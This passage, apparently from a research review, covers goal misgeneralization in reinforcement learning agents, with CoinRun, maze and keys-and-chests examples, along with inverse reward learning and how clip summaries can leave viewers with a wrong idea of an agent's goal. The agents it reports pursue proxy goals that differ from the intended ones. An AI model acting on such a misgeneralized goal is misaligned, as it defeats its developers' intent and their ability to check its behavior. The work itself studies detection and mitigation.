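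On the 10 by 10 grid, a viewer who memorized the agent's route and guessed at random elsewhere would score 100% on held-out runs but average about 39% when tested on every cell.

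## What happens to such a summary when the agent has learned the wrong goal?

Witty and colleagues' Amidar player failed outside its recorded situations by standing still. Other agents stay competent in new situations but pursue a goal other than the intended one, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of it. In one experiment, an agent that had collected a coin at the end of every training level usually ran past coins placed elsewhere. It had learned a *proxy goal*, which matches the intended goal in training but differs from it in other situations.

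Goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of capability, in which the agent stops doing anything useful. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in the same agent, which has to visit colored spheres in a 3D world full of obstacles, in an order it doesn't know at first. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that partner with its usual skill and kept losing points. It did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though its input included the rewards it had just received. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced this agent, reports that it even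 repeats the wrong route after the partner has gone.

The sphere agent's reward wasn't badly specified either, since the agent earned points only for visiting spheres in the right order. By contrast, if designers reward a car only for speed, a car that races past schools is doing what they rewarded. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward misbehaves and still scores well on that reward, while an agent that has misgeneralized scores badly on it. Rereading the reward function may therefore reveal a misspecified reward, but not goal misgeneralization.

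### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

To define the failure formally, Langosco and colleagues needed a test for whether an agent that earns little reward is still pursuing a goal. They distinguish *agents*, which act to achieve a goal, from *devices*, which follow a fixed rule without one. The test takes a run from the new environment and calculates how probable it would be if an agent had produced it. This is the average of the run's probability under each goal being considered, with more weight on goals that seemed more plausible beforehand. The same calculation over fixed rules gives the run's probability if a device had produced it. If the run is more probable for agents than for devices, it counts as goal-directed.

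In symbols, let τ be a run, R a reward function that represents a possible goal, d a device, and η the weight given to each possibility beforehand. The two averages, which Langosco and colleagues call the agent mixture and the device mixture, are:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

A policy has misgeneralized if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average across its runs there. The definition sets no threshold for low reward.

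They tried the test on hand-built runs in a 20-by-20 grid. Every accessible cell was a possible goal, and a device could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it. Smaller numbers in the two middle columns mean a more probable run.

| Run | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that an agent produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, run reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal has moved, run goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
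| Start has moved, run mostly wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Run reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The mixtures correctly pick out the wandering run as the only one without a goal. They don't show whether a goal is the right one, which depends on the reward in the new environment. Both parts of the definition concern runs in the new environment, so nobody can apply it to a pool that contains only training runs. Langosco and colleagues warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For their video-game agents, they instead proposed a goal that plausibly explained what each agent did.

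Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task, but its behavior there must fit a different task. The system doesn't have to represent a goal internally.

### Agents that learned a proxy goal

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on games whose levels a program generates, usually with 100,000 levels per agent. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

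An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed visible ones less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on it. In a replication, Shah and colleagues found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins.

In the first maze experiment, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. Placing the cheese randomly within a small region around the corner during training helped a little, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

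In the second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on location to find it. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and explained their choices by the color channels they relied on rather than a general preference for color over shape. The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow consists of red and green. Agents that differed only in their random seed seem to have learned to find the yellow line through different channels. When offered a yellow gem and a green line, some chose the gem and others the line.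 Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so a developer who trained and tested a handful of agents would probably have missed it.

The fourth game, Keys and Chests, rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

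Short training games can also hide a proxy goal. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent collects apples, avoids monsters, and can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. They trained one agent in 25-step games, in which monsters are almost always present. In 200-step games, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early, but this agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. In clips from its 25-step games, collecting shields would look like sensible caution.

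According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations, and a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not elsewhere. Agents are more likely to learn the proxy if it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, but pursuing one of them elsewhere scores very badly on the other. A training process that guarantees only that the agent pursues the intended goal capably in training may then produce an agent that misgeneralizes.

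The proof shows only that this can happen. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so we can't estimate from them how common it is.

### A thought experiment with the CoinRun agent

In a hypothetical example, a developer uses HIGHLIGHTS to summarize the CoinRun agent. The developer records 50 games on training levels and keeps the five clips with the highest importance.

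The agent is an *actor-critic* agent, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the future reward from each state. It has no Q-values, but the developer can approximate them by simulating each action for one step and adding the critic's estimate for the next state to any reward earned. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a coin 50 steps away is worth about 9.5. In front of a buzzsaw, jumping is worth about 9.5 and walking on 0, so the importance is about 9.5. On flat, empty ground, the importance is close to 0. The summary will consist mostly of narrow escapes, all from games that end at the coin if the agent survives. A viewer would naturally conclude that the agent is good at collecting coins.

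On training levels, an agent that really does seek coins heads for the same place as this one from any position, even after a stray step. The two agents play the same games, and if their critics are accurate, they also have the same importance scores. By the identical-summary argument, HIGHLIGHTS then gives both agents the same five clips. Unlike on the 10 by 10 grid, recording more of the training environment wouldn't help. Even a pool with every position on all 100,000 training levels wouldn't separate the two agents, because the coin is at the end of every level.

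If the developer also records levels with coins in other places, the pool will contain the failure, but HIGHLIGHTS may still leave it out. Suppose a coin is within one step's reach in the middle of a level. Taking it is worth 10, and running on is worth 0 because the agent won't come back, so the true importance is 10. But a critic that ignores the coin still predicts a reward at the end of the level and values running on at, say, 9.5. The estimated importance is then only 0.5, and HIGHLIGHTS selects the buzzsaw clips instead. The same fault kept the cyclist out of the driving summary. Choosing clips by the reward actually earned, as Solomon and colleagues did, would find the failure, because the agent earns nothing in a game that ends without the coin.

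A developer can sometimes find a proxy goal without new recordings by reading the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The agent trained on a level where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava in the same place. It solved the level, but its tree showed that it had not learned the general task.

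### When the critic and the actor disagree

There is good evidence that the CoinRun agent's critic ignores the coin. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The next experiment separated the critic's proxy from the actor's by letting the agent walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed those estimates would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall every time it got there (n = 114). The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and neither was the intended goal.

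HIGHLIGHTS assumes that the scores used to choose clips reflect the same goal as the actions shown in them. That holds for an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value, but in an actor-critic agent, the critic may rank the clips by one proxy while the actor follows another. Someone who learned that the clips showed the moments the agent valued most might conclude that it was trying to reach the wall, and would wrongly expect it to stop there.

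Langosco and colleagues add that an agent could misgeneralize in this way even if its critic had learned the true values. Such a critic would improve the summary because it would give the skipped coin a high score. Viewers would then see the agent run past the coin, provided the pool included a level with the coin away from the end.

Scoring states by the actor's action probabilities, as Huang and colleagues do with entropy, avoids the mismatch because the scores then describe the part of the agent that chooses actions. But if the actor moves right with near-certainty everywhere, the states where it skips the coin score about the same as any others.

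In the CoinRun agent, the actor's actions didn't match the critic's scores even though the two shared most of their network. Many newer agents use separate networks. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs on the family of games that includes CoinRun. With separate networks, the actor held 20% less information identifying individual training levels than a shared network did, and the critic held 35% more. The study didn't cover summaries, but its results suggest that a separate critic's scores may depend more on the details of the training levels than the agent's actions do.

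### Does better training solve the problem?

Placing coins randomly in 2% of the training levels largely fixed the CoinRun agent's behavior. It went for the coin far more often, and adding more such levels helped further. In Shah and colleagues' replication, varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere.

Developers can make this change only if they know which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that searches for the revealing levels automatically. In the paper's terms, a level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores badly on the true goal in that level, as when the cheese is away from the corner.

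Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that ignores the cheese loses at most 1 in each of these levels, or at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore stop at this policy. If 90% of the levels the agent meets after training are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each, it loses more than 0.45 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this result in general. Like the 2026 proof, theirs shows that misgeneralization is possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

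*Minimax regret* training adds an adversary that tries to choose levels with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best possible reward. The agent learns to reduce the highest regret the adversary can find. If the agent ignores displaced cheese, the adversary can choose more levels that contain it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.01 of the best achievable worst case loses at most 0.01 on average over any mixture of the levels available to the adversary, including the mixture the agent encounters in use.

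The experiments used three grid worlds. In two of them, ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly at 1%. The strongest version, which could edit levels and used a solver to find the best possible score in each, generalized well in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

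Developers rarely have a solver that can find the best possible score, so a more realistic version estimated it from the highest score the agent had reached so far. With this estimate, the editing method was less reliable than ordinary training in a version of Keys and Chests, because agents rarely got a high score in distinguishing levels by chance. The theory also assumes that the adversary can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The regret-based methods also failed when training contained no such levels and the edits couldn't create any. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes a related guarantee that the agent will solve every solvable level. It applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing its strategy alone.

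Better training makes a viewer's natural reading of the clips more likely to be true, but it doesn't make the clips better evidence for that reading. When 2% of its 100,000 training levels are changed, the CoinRun agent meets about 2,000 displaced coins. A developer who then records 50 games from the same mixture will get one displaced coin on average and has a 36% chance of getting none. With none, the summary may look just like that of an agent that still has the wrong goal. A viewer would learn more from a sentence about how the coin's position varied in training. The levels that a regret-based adversary selects would probably also be a better source of clips than ordinary training levels, since the agent was doing worst on them.

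An agent's preferences can depend on its whole training history, not just the most recent task. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. In tests, they gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, although its training mazes had contained only one object at a time. Agents trained on a second target still favored features of their first, even when the two shared neither color nor shape. Clips of two agents doing the same final task could therefore look alike even though their earlier training had given them different preferences.

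Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Fitted only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the choices of agents with two. This is encouraging for anyone who knows how an agent was trained, but so far the model has been tested on only one kind of network in one kind of maze, with one random seed per agent. Shape influenced these agents more than color did, the reverse of what the yellow gem experiment suggested.

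### Do these agents have goals?

Some researchers doubt that "goal" describes anything objective in such agents. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what a mouse is pursuing when it runs toward a piece of cheese. It could be that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each answer could be subdivided further. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) similarly describes the distinction between agents and devices as resting on the philosophical view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system has goals, only better and worse ways of modeling it.

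*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with cheese in a 5-by-5-cell region in the upper right corner of the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances, such as how far away the cheese was, was right 82.4% of the time. The agent's network also had eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese, and changing a single value in one of them often sent the agent to a different place. Because the agent sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending partly on the maze, "It goes to the corner" is too simple a description of its behavior.

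But these agents still behave systematically. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. In about 90% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often.

The word "goal" is useful here as long as it stands for a prediction about what the agent will do. A viewer who concludes that the CoinRun agent's goal is to move right will correctly predict that it will pass through the wall. If the viewer decides instead that it wants the coin, they will wrongly expect it to turn aside for a coin in the middle of the level. Someone who never mentions goals but expects the agent to collect the coin wherever it is makes the same mistake.

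## Can examples of behavior show what an agent is trying to do?

A viewer who watches clips of the CoinRun agent and decides that it wants the coin is inferring a goal from behavior. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the formal study of that inference. It starts with observed behavior and looks for a reward function that would make this behavior the best choice.

Inferring an agent's goal is useful because the goal can predict what the agent will do in situations where nobody has observed it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that engineers have inferred reward functions from expert drivers and used them to guide self-driving cars in unfamiliar environments. But many reward functions fit the same behavior.

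Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stands two steps from an apple and four steps from a pear, and the run ends when it reaches either. It walks to the apple. The pear's reward would have come two steps later, so it is discounted by a further factor of 0.81. The choice therefore shows only that the pear is worth at most 1.23 times as much as the apple, so the pear could be worth slightly more than the apple or nothing at all.

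Every observed choice adds an inequality like this, because the action taken must be worth at least as much as each alternative. Many rewards usually satisfy all the inequalities, so an algorithm needs another rule to pick one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published the first algorithms in 2000, proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behavior beats its alternatives by the widest margin. Someone watching clips is more likely to pick whichever goal comes to mind first.

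### Why several rewards fit

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of this ambiguity. They call the first *representational* and consider it superficial. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behavior in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the second set is the first shifted and rescaled. They also include the reward that is equal everywhere, which is consistent with any behavior because it makes all actions equally good.

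*Experimental* ambiguity arises when two rewards favor different behavior only in environments where nobody has observed the agent. In their example, an agent in a grid takes a shortest path to cell x from wherever it starts. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that cell y is also slightly rewarding and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Adding walls can show which is true. If x is now at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, then y must be rewarding. The CoinRun agent's clips are ambiguous in the same way, since "get the coin" and "run right" favor different moves only on levels the clips don't show.

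Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) later described this ambiguity more exactly in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They worked out what an observer still cannot know about the reward after seeing unlimited runs of an optimal agent. In states the agent never visits, the reward could be almost anything, provided it is low enough, or hard enough to reach, that the agent has no reason to leave its usual routes. On the 10 by 10 grid, for instance, the 81 unvisited cells could contain almost any mixture of prizes and penalties, as long as no detour would earn the agent more reward.

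Even in states the agent visits, its behavior doesn't fully determine the reward. A designer can add a bonus for entering a state and take it back, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. This change, called *potential shaping*, turns the reward R(s, a, s′) into R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state, γ the discount factor and Φ any function of the state. The best actions stay the same, and according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of behavior can reveal the change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in a fixed environment, behavior determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in whatever the agent has zero probability of visiting.

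Even showing the agent's exact Q-values next to each clip wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to a shop or a park with equal probability. The average reward is 5 whether the shop gives 10 and the park 0, or the reverse. If the action later always leads to the shop, it is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the environment responds differently in enough states, a reward inferred from the old environment may guarantee nothing in the new one. Their result assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads.

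They also point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the behavior leads to the same result in the intended use. Someone who will only run the CoinRun agent on its training levels doesn't need to know whether its goal is the coin.

### How much a clip is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a clip should change a viewer's mind. Suppose she considers two possible goals for the CoinRun agent, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to reaching the coin and 0.1 to running right. She watches five clips from training levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. Both goals make these clips equally likely, so her probabilities stay the same, however many more clips of this kind she watches.

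She then sees one clip in which the coin is in the middle of the level and the agent runs past it. She thinks this would happen 5% of the time if the agent wanted the coin and 90% of the time if it simply ran right. The new probability that it wants the coin is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.045 / 0.135 = 1/3

A second, independent clip of this kind would lower the probability to 1/37, or about 3%. If the agent had taken the coin in the first such clip, it would have risen to about 99%.

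An example helps a viewer tell rival goals apart if they would lead to different actions in it. State importance doesn't measure this. A narrow escape from a buzzsaw has high importance, but the agent has to survive whether its goal is the coin or the end of the level, so the clip favors neither. The viewer also has to have thought of the rival goal. If it never occurred to her that the agent might just be trying to run right, she may attribute the missed coin to clumsiness.

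Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, built tests that separate rival goals in this way. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square. In one version a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key in every run. An agent that uses keys to open doors would do this, but so would one that is simply drawn to keys. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. It seems to have treated keys mainly as tools while also being somewhat attracted to them, which the runs with the door could not have shown.

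They also rotated and reflected the grids and swapped the start with the goal. Performance did not change significantly, which is evidence against other explanations, such as a preference for one side of the grid.

### Goals and mistakes

The 5% in the calculation is right only if an agent that wants the coin rarely misses one in plain view. If the viewer thinks such an agent would overlook a coin in an unusual place 60% of the time, the same clip lowers her probability that the agent wants the coin only from 0.9 to 0.86. Her conclusion about its goal therefore depends on how competent she thinks it is.

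Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone can't settle how competent an agent is. They were writing about inferring what people want, but the argument applies to any agent whose rationality is unknown. They describe an agent as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and errors. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. Each of these pairs, for example, could produce the CoinRun agent's behavior:

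| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Skilled | For reaching the right-hand end |
| Skilled, but overlooks coins in unusual places | For collecting coins |
| Skilled at doing the worst thing for its reward | For staying away from the right-hand end |
| Follows a fixed rule and ignores its reward | None |

All four pairs give the same policy, so more clips can't rule any of them out, even if the clips cover every possible level. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat this as a further kind of ambiguity, which observing more environments won't necessarily resolve.

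One would normally choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. By this measure the last pair is among the simplest. It needs only a program for the policy and a short instruction to ignore the reward, and no other pair can be much shorter, since every pair has to generate the policy. The third pair is about as simple as the first, since reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols. They add that the explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer than the degenerate ones, since it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

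That last step is a conjecture, and it is open to challenge because a long explanation may still be the shortest way to generate the behavior. If an agent's actions come from a goal and a set of errors, the shortest program for its policy may contain both, and a pair that adds "ignore the reward" to that program would be slightly longer. This objection is weaker against the reversed pair, because the difference in length is tiny and which of the two is shorter can depend on the programming language.

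A second objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and one could always replace their laws with a single law that lists everything that happens. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But physicists succeed if they predict what they observe, which is like predicting an agent's policy. Dividing a known policy into goals and mistakes is a further step that observations of the agent can't check.

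The division may not matter much to a viewer who only wants to predict the agent as it is, because all four pairs in the table lead to the same prediction, that the agent will run past the coin. The predictions differ once somebody changes the agent. If its developers make it better at noticing coins, an agent that wanted coins should start collecting them, while one that was heading for the right-hand end should carry on as before.

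Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's goals must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that algorithms need such assumptions too. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explored algorithms that assume less by learning an agent's biases along with its reward. One test was whether the algorithms could then predict the agent's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

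### Goals and beliefs

Even a fully competent agent with a known goal can be unpredictable if nobody knows what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the environment where it learned, A gives a good outcome for 60% of patients and B for 40%, and the AI knows exactly how each treatment works out for patients with different blood pressure. Doctors then start giving every patient a second drug that improves blood pressure.

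Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree on everything in the original data. With the second drug, one model implies success rates of 80% for A and 20% for B, while the other implies 40% for A and 80% for B. The AI will pick A if it learned the first model and B if it learned the second, and its past choices can't show which one it learned.

They also show when an observer can rule a decision out, which is easier if the new condition was already common in the data. Suppose 90% of patients had the improved blood pressure anyway, and A helped all of them while B helped none. Then A's advantage with the second drug must be at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 in any model that fits the data, so a competent AI won't choose B.

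A language model's goals are uncertain as well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, we can usually guess. Without such a guess, an observer has to infer both a model's goals and its beliefs from the same behavior.

*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) found that an agent's motivations are easier to infer from its behavior than its belief system, which affects how it interprets its objectives. Neural networks analyzed more than 1.5 million sequences of behavior by language-model agents with 36 different profiles. They identified motivations with 98–100% accuracy, but belief systems with at most 34%. This is good evidence that actions can reveal a goal when the candidate goals are known and lead to different behavior. It is weaker evidence about proxy goals, because the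 networks only had to recognize motivations from a fixed set of profiles.

### Designing the test

An observer who can choose the environments can learn much more about an agent's goals than one who is limited to existing recordings. Amin and Singh show that few environments are needed if the experimenter can build any environment and the agent always acts optimally. Suppose there are 100 states. The experimenter arranges them in pairs and lets the agent stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it values more. One environment can hold all the pairs, so about seven rounds of pairing are enough to find the best state, and another seven to find the worst.

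In each remaining state, she then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. If it would rather stay than take a 50% chance of the best, she raises the chance to 75%, and so on. Seven rounds determine the value of every state to within 1% of the full range. The whole procedure takes about 21 environments, and that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

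In a more realistic experiment, the researchers could only add or remove walls in a 10 by 10 maze. One cell was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had an average error of more than 5 for the cell whose reward it estimated least accurately. That error fell to 0.27 after 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it could. With 25 random mazes, it was 0.97 at best. In these trials the observer saw what the agent would do in every cell, which is much more than a few clips show.

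The observer may not need to recover the whole reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the environments she observes differ enough in how they respond to actions, what she learns will carry over to new ones even if part of the reward stays unknown.

It takes even less to check whether an agent has one particular goal. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, designed what they call a "driver's test", a short list of questions that an agent passes only if its behavior is optimal by the tester's reward. They assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it always takes a best action for some reward of its own. They also assume that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. The agent passes if its weights w satisfy

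w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that the tester considers best there, and every action b that she doesn't. Φ(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature that follows from taking a in s and acting optimally by the tester's reward afterwards. Most of these conditions follow from a few others, so the test can be short. In one grid, the tester gives 50 points for reaching a green cell, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each cell of blue water. Two questions are enough for any rational agent. One checks that it would rather go to the green cell than cross more white cells, and the other that it prefers white cells to water.

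Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments are enough to check approximate alignment across all environments with the same states and reward, if the tester can build the test environments and see the agent's whole policy in each.

A tester who can only watch actions cannot verify an agent exactly, because an agent that acts partly at random can give the right answer any finite number of times by luck. The researchers compared several approximate tests. One used critical states as Huang and colleagues define them, but with the tester's Q-values in place of the agent's, which avoids the blind spot that hid the cyclist. However, many of its questions were redundant, because states are often critical for the same reason. A method that selected the routes most informative about the reward needed fewer questions and was almost perfectly accurate.

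In a driving simulator, the best tests built from a simulated person's preferences between pairs of routes classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

### What trained networks do differently

These positive results assume that an agent works out the best action for its reward in any environment. Trained networks don't always do so. If an observer assumed that Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent was acting optimally in the altered games, they would have to conclude that it valued standing still.

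The results also assume a single reward that is the same everywhere. The CoinRun agent's critic assigned high value to being at the end wall, while its actor kept moving right. Mini and colleagues' mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A complicated reward might fit all of this behavior, but it would lose the compactness that makes a goal useful for prediction.

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the tester and the agent use the same features. A tester who describes a maze in terms of gems and lines can't ask about the red and green image channels that some agents use to find their target. They reply that the features can be learned, and that a test may still be useful if the features match only roughly. But most of the short tests also need access to the agent's reward or values, or its answers to questions about which of two routes it prefers.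 A network that only turns images into moves can't answer such questions. Language models can, but their answers may be inconsistent, and it is unclear which to believe. Arghal and colleagues think language-model agents are unlikely to meet the conditions under which experiments could identify a goal.

Discriminating clips are still useful without these guarantees, as long as the agent remains competent in them. The CoinRun agent kept dodging obstacles on the altered levels, so a general loss of skill can't easily explain why it ran past the coin. Suppose it had stood still at the start instead, and the viewer thought this equally unlikely under both goals, say 2%. Her probability that its goal was the coin would stay at 0.9, and she would learn only that the agent can't handle a level where the coin has been moved.

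## What do people conclude about unseen situations after watching examples?

A viewer who applies Bayes' rule learns nothing about an agent's goal from clips that fit every goal she has in mind. Real viewers reason less carefully, and in most experiments researchers ask them only about agents in the situations the clips came from. The most direct test of what people expect in other situations is a small online study in a workshop paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021).

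### A new starting room

The agent had to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms connected by doors. In training it always started in the top-left room and usually succeeded. In the test it started in another room and usually failed. The paper places that room at the bottom right in one sentence and at the top right in others, but either way the agent never entered it in the clips from ordinary recordings.

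Each participant watched ten clips of one of three kinds. *Random* clips were ordinary runs picked by chance. *Critical-state* clips were the ordinary runs that contained the ten states with the lowest entropy, where the agent most strongly favored one action. *Counterfactual* clips showed what the agent did in places it wouldn't normally go.

To make a counterfactual clip, the researchers let the agent act in the training world and pause it at a random moment. A second program, called the exploratory policy, then takes over for a fixed number of steps and moves the agent somewhere unusual. Viewers see what the agent does from when it gets control back until the run ends.

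Having the agent walk to a state ensures that the state is reachable. Placing it directly in a random state would be simpler, but some random states can never occur, such as a car halfway inside a wall. Developers rarely know exactly where an agent will start in use, so Frost and colleagues aimed for an even spread over all reachable states. In this small world, they could program the exploratory policy by hand to pick any reachable cell and go there. If the four rooms are equally large, ten such clips include two or three from the test room on average, and about 6% of the time they include none.

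The method can't reach every kind of distribution shift. Frost and colleagues describe five, which they label A to E:

| Shift | What is different in use | Would counterfactual clips help? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent starts somewhere it could have reached in training | Yes |
| B | The agent starts somewhere it could not have reached in training | Probably not |
| C | A piece of wall is missing | Yes, if the agent's network represents the world much as before |
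| D | Actions have different effects everywhere | Probably not |
| E | Actions have different effects in a few places | Partly |

For a car, ice on every road would be an example of D, and a single icy patch that spins the car onto the verge would be an example of E. Clips from dry roads couldn't show the spin, but they could show how the car drives once it's on the verge. The experiment tested only A, so the other answers are predictions.

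After watching the clips, one set of participants saw the beginning of a run in the test room and chose which of three videos showed how the agent would continue. One video was real. The researchers made the other two with hand-built policies, one that always reached the goal and one that failed in a visibly different way from the real agent. Another set of participants predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from a given position.

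| Clips | Chose the real continuation | People | Predicted success or failure correctly | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Critical states | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Counterfactual | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

Guessing among three videos would be correct 33% of the time. The counterfactual group's lead on that task was statistically significant, but the differences in predicting success were not.

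### Were the viewers misled?

People guessing at random should have picked the real video about a third of the time. A score of 4% suggests that viewers had a definite but wrong expectation of what the agent would do. Frost and colleagues describe the viewers of random and critical-state clips as "actively misled".

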